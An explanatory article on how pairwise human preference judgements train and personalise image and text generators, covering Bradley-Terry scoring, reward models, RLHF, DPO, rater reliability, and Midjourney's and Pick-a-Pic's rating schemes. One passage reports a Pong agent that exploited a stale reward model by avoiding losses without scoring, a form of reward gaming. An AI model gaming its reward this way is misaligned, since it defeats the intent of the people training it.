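# Collecting human pairwise preference judgements for training and personalising image and text generators

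## How a choice between two outputs trains a model

A pairwise preference judgement is a person's choice of the better of two outputs from an AI system, usually made for the same prompt. Companies and researchers collect these judgements, sometimes by the million, to train image and text generators or to fit a generator to one person's taste. A rater is anyone who makes these choices, whether a paying customer, a volunteer, a crowd worker or a contractor. A label is the recorded result of one choice or of several combined.

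A rater might see the prompt "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" and two pictures that two image generators made from it. Ma and colleagues (2025) collected choices of this kind for *HPSv3* and told raters to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, to disregard the size of the image, and to "choose the one you prefer". When the rater clicks on the left picture, the database stores the prompt, the chosen picture, the rejected picture and, if the collector keeps it, an identifier for the rater. It doesn't record why the rater chose the left picture or how much better it was.

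### Why ask for a comparison

Asking people which of two pictures is better avoids a problem with asking them to rate one picture from 1 to 5. Two people who like a picture equally may give it a 3 and a 4, so its average rating depends on who rated it as well as how good it is. A strict rater and a generous one can still agree on which picture is better.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) said they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds over each pair. When a computer replaced the rater and gave perfect answers, models learned much better from comparisons than from scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on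 the Atari games. In *Finding the subjective truth*, Rapidata, a company that sells human judgements, gives ease as the reason for showing people two images instead of asking for ratings.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tried both methods on the same people. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as brush technique and composition. They first gave marks from 1 to 5 and, after two days' rest, compared the paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the consensus ranking of that expert's panel. The correlations, where 1 would mean an identical order, ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for marks. The experts also used the scale differently. Their average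 marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s from 10% to 81%.

That is a real advantage, but comparisons took about 108 of the 115 expert-hours. For each quality, an expert made 612 comparisons but gave only 50 marks, so some of the steadiness may come from the larger number of judgements. A fairer check converts each expert's marks into the choices they imply on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly, and on 28.7% using the choices implied by their marks. Direct comparison still produced more agreement, but the experts had seen every painting once before they compared them, and Zhao and colleagues concede that familiarity may have helped.

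Comparisons also lose information about absolute quality. A panel can rank fifty bad paintings perfectly without revealing that they are all bad. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by using the few paintings whose marks the experts agreed on most closely to anchor the ranking to the 1-to-5 scale.

Ratings and comparisons don't always measure the same thing, so a collector's choice of format can affect which preferences are recorded. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings and rankings of the same AI-written answers and found that the two implied contradictory preferences in about 60% of cases. Ties explain part of the disagreement, because people gave the two answers equal ratings 40.8% of the time but judged them equal in only 30.9% of direct comparisons. When people rated one answer higher, the ratings matched the ranking more often than not.

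### From clicks to scores

To train anything on clicks, a developer has to turn them into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It assigns every output a score, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

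If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, because the formula uses only the gap. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no zero point that means "acceptable", which explains the example of the fifty bad paintings.

Developers train a reward model so that they can score outputs no rater has judged. The model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model for text is usually a language model with one extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert still treats Bradley-Terry reward models as the usual choice for preference tuning.

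Training needs a measure of how wrong the network was about each click. That measure is the loss:

loss = −ln P(the choice the rater actually made)

With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the forecast is a 69% chance that the rater picks A. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater picks A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the rater picks B. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. The push on the gap between the scores equals the difference between forecast and outcome, so it is 0.31 upward if the rater picks A and 0.69 downward if the rater picks B. If 70 raters in 100 choose A, the upward and downward pushes cancel when the forecast reaches 70%, at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Given enough clicks on a pair, and a network free to fit them, the gap settles at the value that reproduces A's win rate.

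Ties have no place in the basic formula, and collectors handle them in different ways. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side and threw out pairs that the rater could not compare at all. Zhao and colleagues made one of their two sets of scores with a version of Bradley-Terry that has a third outcome:

P(tie) = v·exp(m) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + v·exp(m)), where a and b are the two scores and m is their average

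The number v represents how readily raters call a draw. With the scores above and v at 0.5, A wins 56% of the time, B wins 25% and 19% are ties. Excluding ties, A still wins 69% of the time. Raters differ in how readily they call a draw, which is a milder form of the scale-use problem. Among the painting experts, tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%.

### Putting the scores to work

The simplest use of a reward model, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces several candidates for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Stability AI's *Pick-a-Pic* tested this by making many versions of each image, varying the random starting noise and the wording of the prompt. Human raters preferred the versions selected by PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices, to those selected by CLIP-H, a general-purpose measure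 of how well an image matches a text. The method takes extra computing time because several candidates are generated and discarded for each one shown.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the generator itself. The generator answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times without a rater, which reduces the amount of human feedback needed. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the game or simulator.

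It is also where things go wrong, because a reward model is reliable only for outputs resembling those that raters judged. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting fresh comparisons during training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, and the rallies went on indefinitely. RLHF for language models therefore usually includes a charge for straying from the starting point:

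maximise: average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the generator's own outputs. The developer sets β. At β = 0.1, an output that has become ten times as likely gets a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. This is much smaller than a score advantage of 0.8 but larger than an advantage of 0.1.

RLHF received the most attention when ChatGPT appeared, but it is now one of several training stages. In Lambert's account, developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, and they also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. They use preference training for qualities that a program cannot check, largely style and others that are hard to quantify.

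Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible generator gives each output its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged, this means that an output's score equals β × ln(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every output to that prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only gaps between scores, so the constant cancels. The generator's own probabilities can then do the job of the scores, and the clicks can train it directly:

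loss = −ln (1 / (1 + exp(−d))), where d = β × (ln(p(W)/q(W)) − ln(p(L)/q(L)))

W is the output the rater chose and L the one the rater rejected; p is the probability that the generator in training gives an output, and q is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Before training, p and q are equal, so the gap d is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of W and halves that of L. At β = 0.1, the gap becomes 0.14, the forecast rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. A gap of 0.85 would require the ratio of the two probabilities to change by a factor of about 4,800. Spread over a text of 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), this is roughly 4% per token.

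DPO is far easier to run than RLHF, and Diffusion-DPO adapts it for image generators. But Lambert thinks reinforcement learning keeps winning out for language models.

### What a 70% win rate can hide

Every one of these methods learns from the same clicks, and the same clicks can come from very different people. Suppose many raters see one pair, each of them once, and 70% choose A. At least three populations would produce that figure:

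(a) Ambivalent raters. Each person is 70% likely to pick A.

(b) Divided raters. Seventy per cent of people always pick A, and 30% always pick B.

(c) Careless raters make half of all clicks at random, and attentive raters pick A 90% of the time. A therefore gets 70% of the clicks (half of 90% plus half of 50%).

The fitted gap is 0.85 in all three cases. For ambivalent raters, it is correct. For divided raters, it matches no individual's preference, and a generator tuned on it will keep giving three people in ten the output they always reject, so these raters need personalisation. For careless raters, the true gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and random clicking has shrunk it by more than half. The collector needs better quality control in this case, and personalising would waste effort.

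Collecting more choices of the same kind won't show which population produced the figure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that, unless the vote is unanimous, anonymous either-or choices determine only the overall rate at which A is chosen. The paper also considers raters who have no preference but are forced to choose. If 40% of raters prefer A and the other 60% would have skipped the question but choose at random instead, A again wins 70% of the vote. Survey researchers call such forced answers non-attitudes, and a tie or skip button makes them visible.

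The collector can tell lasting differences of taste from passing ones by showing the same rater the same pair twice. The agreement rate, which is how often two randomly drawn raters who see the same pair make the same choice, is 58% in all three populations (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The populations differ in how often raters make a different choice the second time.

| Raters | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Correct on near-certain test items | Remedy |
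|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ambivalent | 42% | 42% | about 100% | none needed |
| (b) Divided | 42% | 0% | about 100% | personalisation |
| (c) Careless | 42% | 42% | about 75% | quality control |

Saravanan and colleagues showed that the difference between the two kinds of disagreement equals half the variance between people's average choices, which makes it an exact measure of lasting disagreement. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous clicks did little better than chance at deciding whether to average disagreement away, personalise, or ask again. With repeated questions and a way to abstain, the rule reliably decided correctly. The simulated data were generated from the theory, so these results confirm the mathematics but don't show how human raters would behave.

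Repeats cannot distinguish ambivalent raters from careless ones, as the table shows. The problem is worse when only some raters are careless. If half the raters always click at random, the other half pay attention, and the win rate is still 70%, people disagree with themselves only 34% of the time. The 8-point difference from 42% then looks like a difference in taste, and a collector who trusted it would be personalising for raters who chose at random.

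The last column of figures concerns gold-standard questions, which are test items with known or near-certain answers, mixed into the ordinary work to check a rater's care. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who is attentive on some fraction of clicks and guesses at random on the rest, as in population (c). On an item that every attentive person gets right, someone who guesses half the time scores about 75%. Once the collector knows that half the clicks are guesses, they can work out from the observed 70% preference that the attentive clicks favour the same output 90% of the time. Years earlier, Christiano and colleagues had made a cruder allowance for guessing by building a fixed 10% chance of a random answer into their reward model.

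Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for gold-standard questions: the answer should be highly certain, and the item should look like the ordinary ones. In experiments with crowd workers, they found that questions chosen this way revealed raters' behaviour better than the traditional survey method of telling people which option to tick. Certainty is the harder requirement to meet when the questions are about taste. If the collector had used the 70% pair as a test item, with A as the right answer, every honest rater in population (b) who preferred B would have failed.

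Agreement rates need similar caution. In *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues had ten trained annotators judge each pair. They treated a nine-to-one vote as a clear winner and discarded evenly split pairs for lack of consensus. That makes sense for judging quality, but two firmly opposed camps would also produce an even split, and discarding the pair removes the evidence that they exist. High agreement may only mean that the questions were easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters agreed with one another 95% of the time on which of two captions better fitted its image, which the researchers attributed partly to large differences in quality within many of the pairs. The painting experts give a better idea of hard cases. When Zhao and colleagues included 30 repeated pairs, individual experts made the same choice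 again 78.3% to 93.3% of the time, so even specialists are evidently less firm than population (b).

### Adding the user to the score

An ordinary reward model gives each output the same score for every user. The basic form of personalisation adds a learned description of the user, so the same picture can get different scores for different people.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, do this with a list of weights. They first had an AI model mark 50,000 images for the presence or absence of about 512 visual attributes, covering such things as art style, colour palette and mood. A second network compressed the attributes into 50 dimensions, and a third learned to score any image on each of them. All users share these parts. What belongs to the individual is a set of 50 weights:

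score for user u = (weight 1 × dimension 1) + … + (weight 50 × dimension 50)

The user's weights are fitted to their own past choices with the same Bradley-Terry loss as before. If A scores one unit higher than B on a single dimension, such as how photographic it looks, a shared model would settle on a weight of 0.85 and give every one of the divided raters a 70% chance of choosing A. With separate weights, the people who always choose A might end up at +4 and the others at −4, which would change the predicted chance of choosing A to 98% for the first group and 2% for the second.

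A dozen recorded choices provide little information about a person's preferences, so Bai and colleagues build each weight from a population average plus a personal deviation, and penalise large deviations. A new user's weights start close to the average and move away from it as choices accumulate. To generate an image, their method keeps the generator frozen and adjusts the starting random noise step by step to raise the user's personal score.

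They tested the weights on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image choices, and correctly predicted about 77% of the choices held back from training. For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 69.3% when everyone shared one set of weights. The personalised images won 63% of comparisons with images from the unpersonalised generator. Other attempts have gained less. The model in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), which infers a new user's taste from 15 rated images, ordered pairs correctly for individual users 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the general-purpose HPSv3 model. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes users in words instead of numbers. A model writes out the likely reasons for a user's earlier choices, and the reward model uses that text when it judges a new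 pair.

How far predictions can improve beyond 77% depends on which population the users resemble. If they were all ambivalent, as in (a), even a perfect description of them would predict no more than 70% of their choices on that pair, whereas if they were divided, it would predict every choice. Telling the two cases apart requires asking the same users about the same pair more than once, and any personalisation requires the collector to record who made each click.

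## Midjourney: rating images to unlock personalisation

Midjourney, a Californian company, sells subscriptions to an image generator and asks its own customers which of its pictures they like. Rating was voluntary at first, with a small prize. Since April 2025 it has also been a condition of using new models, beginning with V7.

### From an optional extra to a condition of use

A prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified. Someone who types "a home" hasn't said whether they want a photograph or a watercolour, a cottage or a tower block, so the generator has to fill in those details. Midjourney's launch announcement, *Personalization (--p)*, describes the model's defaults as "the combined biases and preferences of our community". Personalisation replaces some of those defaults with the customer's own taste. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said that personalisation is a change in the model's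 bias, not a style, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

The feature appeared in June 2024, and *“The” Midjourney model personalization guide* (Gülen, 2024) was explaining it to users by 12 June. A customer needed roughly 200 ratings, which could be choices between two images or likes on the site's public Explore page. They could then turn on their profile by adding "--p" to a prompt. Anyone who tried this too early got an error message and a request to rank more images, according to Midjourney's help page, *Personalization*. A setting from 0 to 1,000 controlled how strongly the profile affected the picture. Each profile also had a short code, which other people could paste into their prompts to use that customer's profile.

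By the end of 2024, Midjourney required fewer ratings to start a personalisation profile. The Decoder's *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support* reported the change among that year's last releases. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile could start at 40 ratings and should be "fairly stable by 200". It would still improve at 2,000, but nobody should need 10,000 any more. Customers could now keep several profiles for different projects.

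V7 arrived in April 2025 with personalisation switched on by default. Midjourney wrote in *V7 Alpha*, "You must unlock your personalization to use it," and estimated that this would take about five minutes. Customers could switch personalisation off, but only after rating images. The announcement didn't say how many ratings were required. Five minutes would allow 1.5 seconds per pair if the threshold was 200 ratings, or 7.5 seconds if it was 40. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds over each pair of clips.

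Like V7, V8.1 requires an unlocked profile, according to Prompt FAQs' *V8.1 Community Release Notes* (2026). It was released on 14 April 2026. Midjourney's *Using the Website* confirms that V7 profiles also work with V8.2, so existing customers don't have to start again. *AI Image Generation*, an independent guide, says that people who build a new profile choose from a larger pool of images than before.

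After releasing niji 7, its model for anime images, Midjourney also introduced a new way to rate images, a page where customers scroll through many images and click the ones they like. In *Personalization and Web Updates*, the company said this should be faster, more accurate and more fun, and would spare people from "feeling anxious about 1v1 image comparisons". It published no measurements of the gain in accuracy.

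The gain in speed is easy to believe, but the new clicks mean something different. When a rater must pick exactly one image from a grid, the Bradley-Terry model extends naturally:

P(picking image i) = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over every image in the grid

With two images this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. With more, a single click records that the customer preferred the chosen image to all the others shown. But on the scrolling page, a customer may click several images or none. They may have disliked an unclicked image, or scrolled past without noticing it. A developer who treats every unclicked image as a loser will therefore add some dislikes to the profile that the customer doesn't have.

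### Which choices train the shared model

In 2024, a single click on a pair of images helped to improve Midjourney's algorithms, choose pictures for the Explore page and, once personalisation existed, build the rater's profile. As of June 2026, Midjourney separates this work into tasks, which it lists on its help page *Complete Tasks*.

| Task | What the rater does | What the choice feeds |
|---|---|---|
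| Image aesthetics | clicks favourite images while scrolling through a grid | the rater's own profile |
| Curating the Explore page | picks the image in each grid that deserves to be featured | what everyone sees on the site |
| New version rating | picks the more appealing of two images, or skips | the tuning of a model before release |

The wording of the tasks matters as much as the layout. A customer might want gloomy charcoal sketches from their own prompts and still think a cheerful oil painting deserves the front page. If the company pooled the two answers, it would mix the customer's taste with their guess about what suits an audience.

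Midjourney collects the new version ratings in what it calls rating parties. It held four rounds shortly before V8 reached the European market on 17 March 2026, the date given in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The images changed between rounds, but the instructions barely did. Raters saw two images made from random prompts by other users, chose the one they found more beautiful by their own taste, and skipped the pair if they were unsure.

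For the first round, Midjourney deliberately made pictures that were plain, boring "and even bad". Its post *V8 Rating Party!* asked people not to worry about the quality and said that "labeling 'junk' is a very important part of our process" because such images help the system learn what new things the community wants. Bad pictures are also useful because a generator produces many of them during training, and a reward model trained only on good ones couldn't score them reliably.

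The second round focused on prompts that ask for written words in the image, such as a shop sign. Midjourney planned to run it for one day to see whether it could improve V8's typography before release. But in *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, Midjourney still told raters to select the more beautiful image. A rater could follow this instruction and still choose a lovely shopfront with a misspelt sign over a dull one with correct spelling. The model would then learn about lettering from these ratings only insofar as misspellings made images less beautiful to raters. Asking separately which image had the correct text would have tested the lettering more directly.

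When it announced the third round of the *V8 Rating Party*, Midjourney said that it had been learning what was "bad" and now wanted to learn what was "good". According to the last announcement, the final round was instead meant to calibrate the personalisation system for V8. It showed pairs with strongly different aesthetics and was to run until release.

So shared and personal labels aren't completely separate. Someone who chose between a neon collage and a pale ink drawing in the final round was helping Midjourney work out how tastes differ across all its users, and every personal profile depends on that knowledge. After the parties, Midjourney also asked customers for feedback and help in *V8 Alpha*, which opened an early version of the model for testing.

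### The free hour

Midjourney rewarded users for rating images before it offered personalisation profiles. Midjourney's *Earn Free Hours* describes a scheme that gave the top 2,000 image rankers each day an hour of fast GPU time, which is computing time for making more images. The hour expired after 30 days and required an active subscription. This was a cheap way to buy labels because the company gave away at most 2,000 hours a day, however many customers took part and however many pairs they rated.

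The scheme also rewards quantity rather than care. Suppose a place in the top 2,000 takes 1,000 ratings. Someone who looks at each pair for four seconds needs 67 minutes, someone who presses keys at random twice a second needs a little over eight, and someone who runs a script needs to spend no time rating. All three receive the same one-hour reward. Because the threshold is relative, each fast clicker who takes a place also raises the number of ratings others need, so careful raters have to work faster or stop competing.

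Some time before the June 2024 launch, Midjourney suspended the reward of free GPU hours because of "extensive automation / abuse". It said in *Halting free-gpu rewards* that a large group seemed to be abusing the ranking page for free hours, "perhaps as much as 50%", and that this was starting to hurt its systems. Midjourney would rely on "altruism and fun" instead. It also told raters it hoped their work would lead to new abilities such as model personalisation, which was still in development.

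The 50% in the announcement could refer to people or to ratings. If half of all ratings were random, a picture that attentive people choose 90% of the time would win only 70% of its votes, as in the careless population described earlier. The company would need roughly nine times as many votes as it would with attentive raters alone to be equally sure which picture people preferred. But if half of the people were clicking at random, and eight times as fast as the rest, they would supply eight ninths of the ratings. The same picture would then win about 54% of its votes, and the company would need more than 200 times as many votes as with attentive raters alone.

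Before personalisation launched, Midjourney brought back the free GPU hour for each of the top 2,000 raters, this time with new systems for detecting bots and abuse. In the announcement, *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, it warned that using bots or "mashing random buttons over and over" could get an account banned. It also advised that ranking was fastest with the 1 and 2 keys.

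As of June 2026, Midjourney still gave one extra hour to the 2,000 people who rated the most images each day, with no guarantee for other participants. Surveys about personality and taste do bring guaranteed hours. Midjourney has added policing to the rating scheme but hasn't said how much abuse remains.

Policing is harder here than in work with right answers. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that raters differ in expertise, attention and diligence, and that existing Bradley-Terry methods either ignore those differences or come without a guarantee that the calculation will settle on an answer. A simple way to include them is to give each rater r an attention level q, between 0 and 1:

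P(r picks A) = q × P(A over B) + (1 − q) × 0.5

Somebody who clicks at random has a q of zero, so their votes don't affect the scores. But q is hard to estimate. If the company estimates it by comparing a rater with the majority, a customer who loves murky brown abstracts will look much like one who isn't paying attention. Response times and repeated pairs help to tell the two apart.

Personalisation gives users an incentive to rate carefully, because a customer who clicks at random gets a profile fitted to noise. The incentive is weak for people who compete for the free hour but never use a profile, and for new subscribers who only want access to the latest model and plan to switch personalisation off.

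### What 40 or 200 ratings can teach

Midjourney hasn't published how it turns ratings into a profile. Open research offers at least one workable method. Bai and colleagues represent each user's taste as a list of personal weights on shared visual dimensions.

That method makes it possible to check whether the company's numbers are plausible. Take a single dimension. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one click adds this much information about the user's weight:

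information = x² × p × (1 − p)

Here x is how far apart the two images are on the dimension, and p is the chance that the user picks the first. The typical error in the estimated weight is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If the images are always one unit apart and the user has no strong leaning, each click adds 0.25 to the total information. The error then shrinks as follows.

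| Ratings | Midjourney's description | Typical error in the weight | A true 50% chance might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | enough to start | 0.32 | 58% |
| 200 | "fairly stable" | 0.14 | 54% |
| 2,000 | still better | 0.04 | 51% |
| 10,000 | no longer needed in practice | 0.02 | 50.5% |

The pattern fits what the company told its users. The first 200 ratings improve personalisation more than the next 1,800, which take nine times the effort.

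But a real profile has many dimensions, which makes the early numbers less reassuring. If there are 50 weights to estimate, 40 ratings are too few to determine them, because infinitely many combinations of weights would fit equally well. If Midjourney starts new users near the population average, as Bai and colleagues do, a profile built on 40 ratings mostly reflects the community's taste, with a slight adjustment for the user's own.

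This may be why early users sometimes saw little change. Tom's Guide's *I just tried Midjourney's new 'Personalize' feature* reported that in most cases there would be little difference, especially for people who don't use Midjourney heavily, but that those who put in the time could make something unique.

### Choosing better pairs

A customer with five minutes can't give thousands of ratings, so Midjourney's other option is to ask better questions. Active learning does this by using the answers so far to choose the next question. In a short assessment, *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024) called the new personalisation feature "inefficient, noisy, and crude" but still useful, and recommended it. Gwern argued that more active learning and a better interface could improve it greatly.

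A small example shows how much there is to gain. Suppose that a user's taste is one of 1,024 possible profiles, all equally likely. Picking out one of them takes 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. The expected gain from showing a pair is

gain = H(average forecast) − average of H(forecast under each profile)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a choice, which is greatest, at one bit, when p is 50%. The first term measures how unsure the program is about the coming click. The second measures how unsure it would be even if it knew the user's taste perfectly, and no amount of questioning removes that part.

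Assume that users follow their taste 90% of the time and slip on the remaining 10%. Now compare three kinds of pair:

- Half of the profiles favour A and half favour B. The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so the program needs at least 19 such clicks.
- Ninety per cent of the profiles favour A, perhaps because B has a mangled hand. The gain is 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits, and the minimum rises to about 47 clicks.
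- Every profile is indifferent between A and B. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0, and the program could ask for ever.

The second kind of pair helps train the shared model, which has to learn that mangled hands are bad, but it wastes the time of a customer who is building a profile. This explains the design of the V8 rounds rather well, since junk images help to find common standards and strongly different styles help to calibrate personal taste.

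A simple program that selects pairs with a 50% forecast would include pairs the rater is indifferent between, where the answers are random. The formula avoids this by subtracting the second term. A skip button also helps if people use it.

Real tastes are too varied to fit into 1,024 types, so a real profile would need far more ratings than these counts. Even so, needing 2.5 times fewer ratings with well-chosen pairs than with badly chosen ones is a substantial reduction. Midjourney said at the end of 2024 that setting up a profile had become up to five times faster. It didn't say why, but better pairs or a better starting average could explain it.

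### How well the profiles work

The fullest insider account of personalisation comes from the team behind niji, the anime model that Midjourney makes with the company Spellbrush. Nijijourney's *Introducing Personalization!* (5 September 2024) asked users for at least 200 ratings on a separate page and gave unusually specific advice on how to rate.

Midjourney's team advised users to skip a pair if they disliked both pictures. It reckoned that 200 ratings of pictures someone really likes are more useful than 1,000 of pictures they don't. A comparison records only which picture the user prefers, so choosing the less ugly of two pictures moves the profile towards it exactly as choosing a favourite would. But someone who skips every picture of a man ends up with a profile that produces poor pictures of men, so the team told users to judge each picture by the standards of its own category.

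The team also ran a blind test. Participants ranked pairs, and the team built a style from each person's rankings and used it to generate images in many categories. The team then shuffled everyone's images together and asked the participants to choose their favourites. Many of the images looked dubious to the author, but "their owners never fail to pick them every time". This is encouraging because the judges were the people whose taste the styles were meant to capture. However, the account doesn't give the number of participants or choices, and a 100% success rate in an informal test is somewhat suspicious. The 63% that Bai and colleagues measured for their own method, against an unpersonalised generator, is more believable.

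An accident early in development gave better evidence that a person's profile is steady. The team invited ten people to make about 10,000 ratings each and found that three of the finished styles were identical. When asked, the organiser of the event admitted that two people hadn't turned up and that he had completed the ratings three times himself. Neither random clicking nor a passing mood could have produced the same style each time. But he was only one person, and he made 50 times the usual number of ratings, so the result doesn't show that a profile is equally steady at 200.

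The team drew a different lesson from the episode, writing that at 10,000 ratings a personal style is "as unique as a fingerprint" and that "we accidentally identified a person with it". It also noticed other things that people hadn't meant to disclose. The styles that produced extremely handsome men all belonged to women, and a prompt for a cat in pajamas gave such different results across styles that the team thought it could measure how much someone likes cats. The team compared these observations to horoscopes and advised taking them with a grain of salt, but a record of enough choices can still reveal facts about the chooser that no single choice does.

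### What customers have agreed to

Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), its contract with customers, doesn't mention ratings. The current version took effect on 27 May, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, found it still in place on 21 October. Customers grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free copyright licence over their "Content", which means their prompts, the images they make, and material they provide, such as messages, photos and documents. A rating made by clicking on one of two pictures doesn't fit easily into that list, and it is doubtful that anyone could hold copyright in it.

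Midjourney's terms include a section for customers who volunteer to translate the website. It assigns all rights in the translations to Midjourney and says that volunteers should expect neither payment nor credit. The terms have no comparable section for raters. They do forbid automated tools and limit each user to one account, which are rules that someone abusing the free hour would break. Midjourney may also ban anyone at any time for any reason.

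The only plain statements that ratings go into training are in documents Midjourney writes for regulators. Its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), required by a Californian law, lists "human-provided annotations, ratings, and preferences" among the training data, along with data that users provide through the service. In its European summary, Midjourney mentions preference data for both images and video, and confirms that interactions with the model, such as prompts, helped train it. Neither document gives the number of ratings or distinguishes rating parties from personal profiles. The *Midjourney Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

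The privacy policy covers ratings only by implication. ConductAtlas compared the version of 3 September 2026 with the one it replaced. Under both, the company automatically collects "usage data" as people use the service, and may use personal data to improve it. The older version, Midjourney's *Privacy Policy* (2025), also says that the company collects and discloses inferences, meaning conclusions that could build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. The comparison shows no change to that entry. An aesthetic profile made from hundreds of choices seems to fit that description. Under the policy, the surveys that earn guaranteed hours may also collect characteristics such as age, sex or religion with the customer's consent.

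Anything a Midjourney customer makes in a shared Discord channel is visible to everyone there. HPDv3, a research dataset from outside the company, also reuses selections that Midjourney users made on Discord.

Customers can export their data or delete their account, and Californians have a right to make the company erase their personal information from its records. The policy doesn't mention models already trained on that information. A customer who leaves can withdraw their profile, but the ratings they gave at a party for V8 may already have helped set the defaults for everyone else.

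## Pick-a-Pic: free images in return for public preference records

Midjourney keeps its customers' ratings private. In 2023 a group of researchers set out to collect the same kind of data and release it publicly. Their website, Pick-a-Pic, generated free images for people willing to choose between them and let the researchers publish the choices. Yuval Kirstain, Adam Polyak and Omer Levy of Tel Aviv University led the project with a colleague from the Technion and two from Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generators and also supplied computing power. Much of the open research on image preferences has since used their data.

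### A new picture for every choice

A visitor typed a prompt and got two images. They picked the one they preferred or declared a tie, and the site replaced the rejected image with a new one. This repeated until the visitor changed the prompt. The images came from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early versions of Stable Diffusion XL, so the choices could also show which generator people liked best.

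This arrangement gave visitors a decent reason to choose honestly, because the chosen image stayed on the screen and anyone who clicked at random would soon lose the picture they liked. But clicking was also the only way to see another image for the same prompt, which gave impatient visitors a reason to hurry.

Keeping the winner makes a series of choices less informative for training a model than the same number of choices between unrelated images. In the training data, the average prompt has between 15 and 16 choices. By the fifteenth, the visitor has seen 16 images. If their taste is consistent and all the images come from one generator, the newest image has a one in 16 chance of being the best so far, so the old favourite nearly always wins.

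While piloting the site, Stability AI and its university partners tried three formats: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. They reported, without giving figures, that two images with ties produced the best user engagement and the best agreement between raters. Without a tie button, some clicks come from users who have no preference, which probably explains much of the difference in agreement. The four-image format does collect more information per click, since each choice shows that one image beat three others.

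To keep out careless raters, the team monitored users instead of testing them with gold-standard questions. Visitors logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team checked the activity logs and banned people who judged unreasonably fast, ran several copies of the site at once or generated sexual images. It also blocked prompts that contained phrases from a list. Each person could make at most 1,000 choices, though the team raised the limit from time to time. The cap limited how much one person's taste or carelessness could affect the data, unlike Midjourney's daily contest, which rewards the people who rate most.

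By the time the team wrote its paper, 6,394 people had made 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts, an average of about 152 choices per person. For its experiments, the team used an earlier version, filtered to remove sexual content, with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 people. It set aside another 500 examples for tuning and 500 for testing, each with a prompt from a different person. A later release, v2, has about a million examples.

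### What the volunteers made public

Everyone who used the site explicitly agreed to share their interactions in a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists what each record includes, such as the prompt, both images, the model that generated each one, the user's choice, the time and a numeric user ID. On the project's page, Stability AI and its partners said they were uploading almost everything they collected, including a separate dataset of the images people had downloaded.

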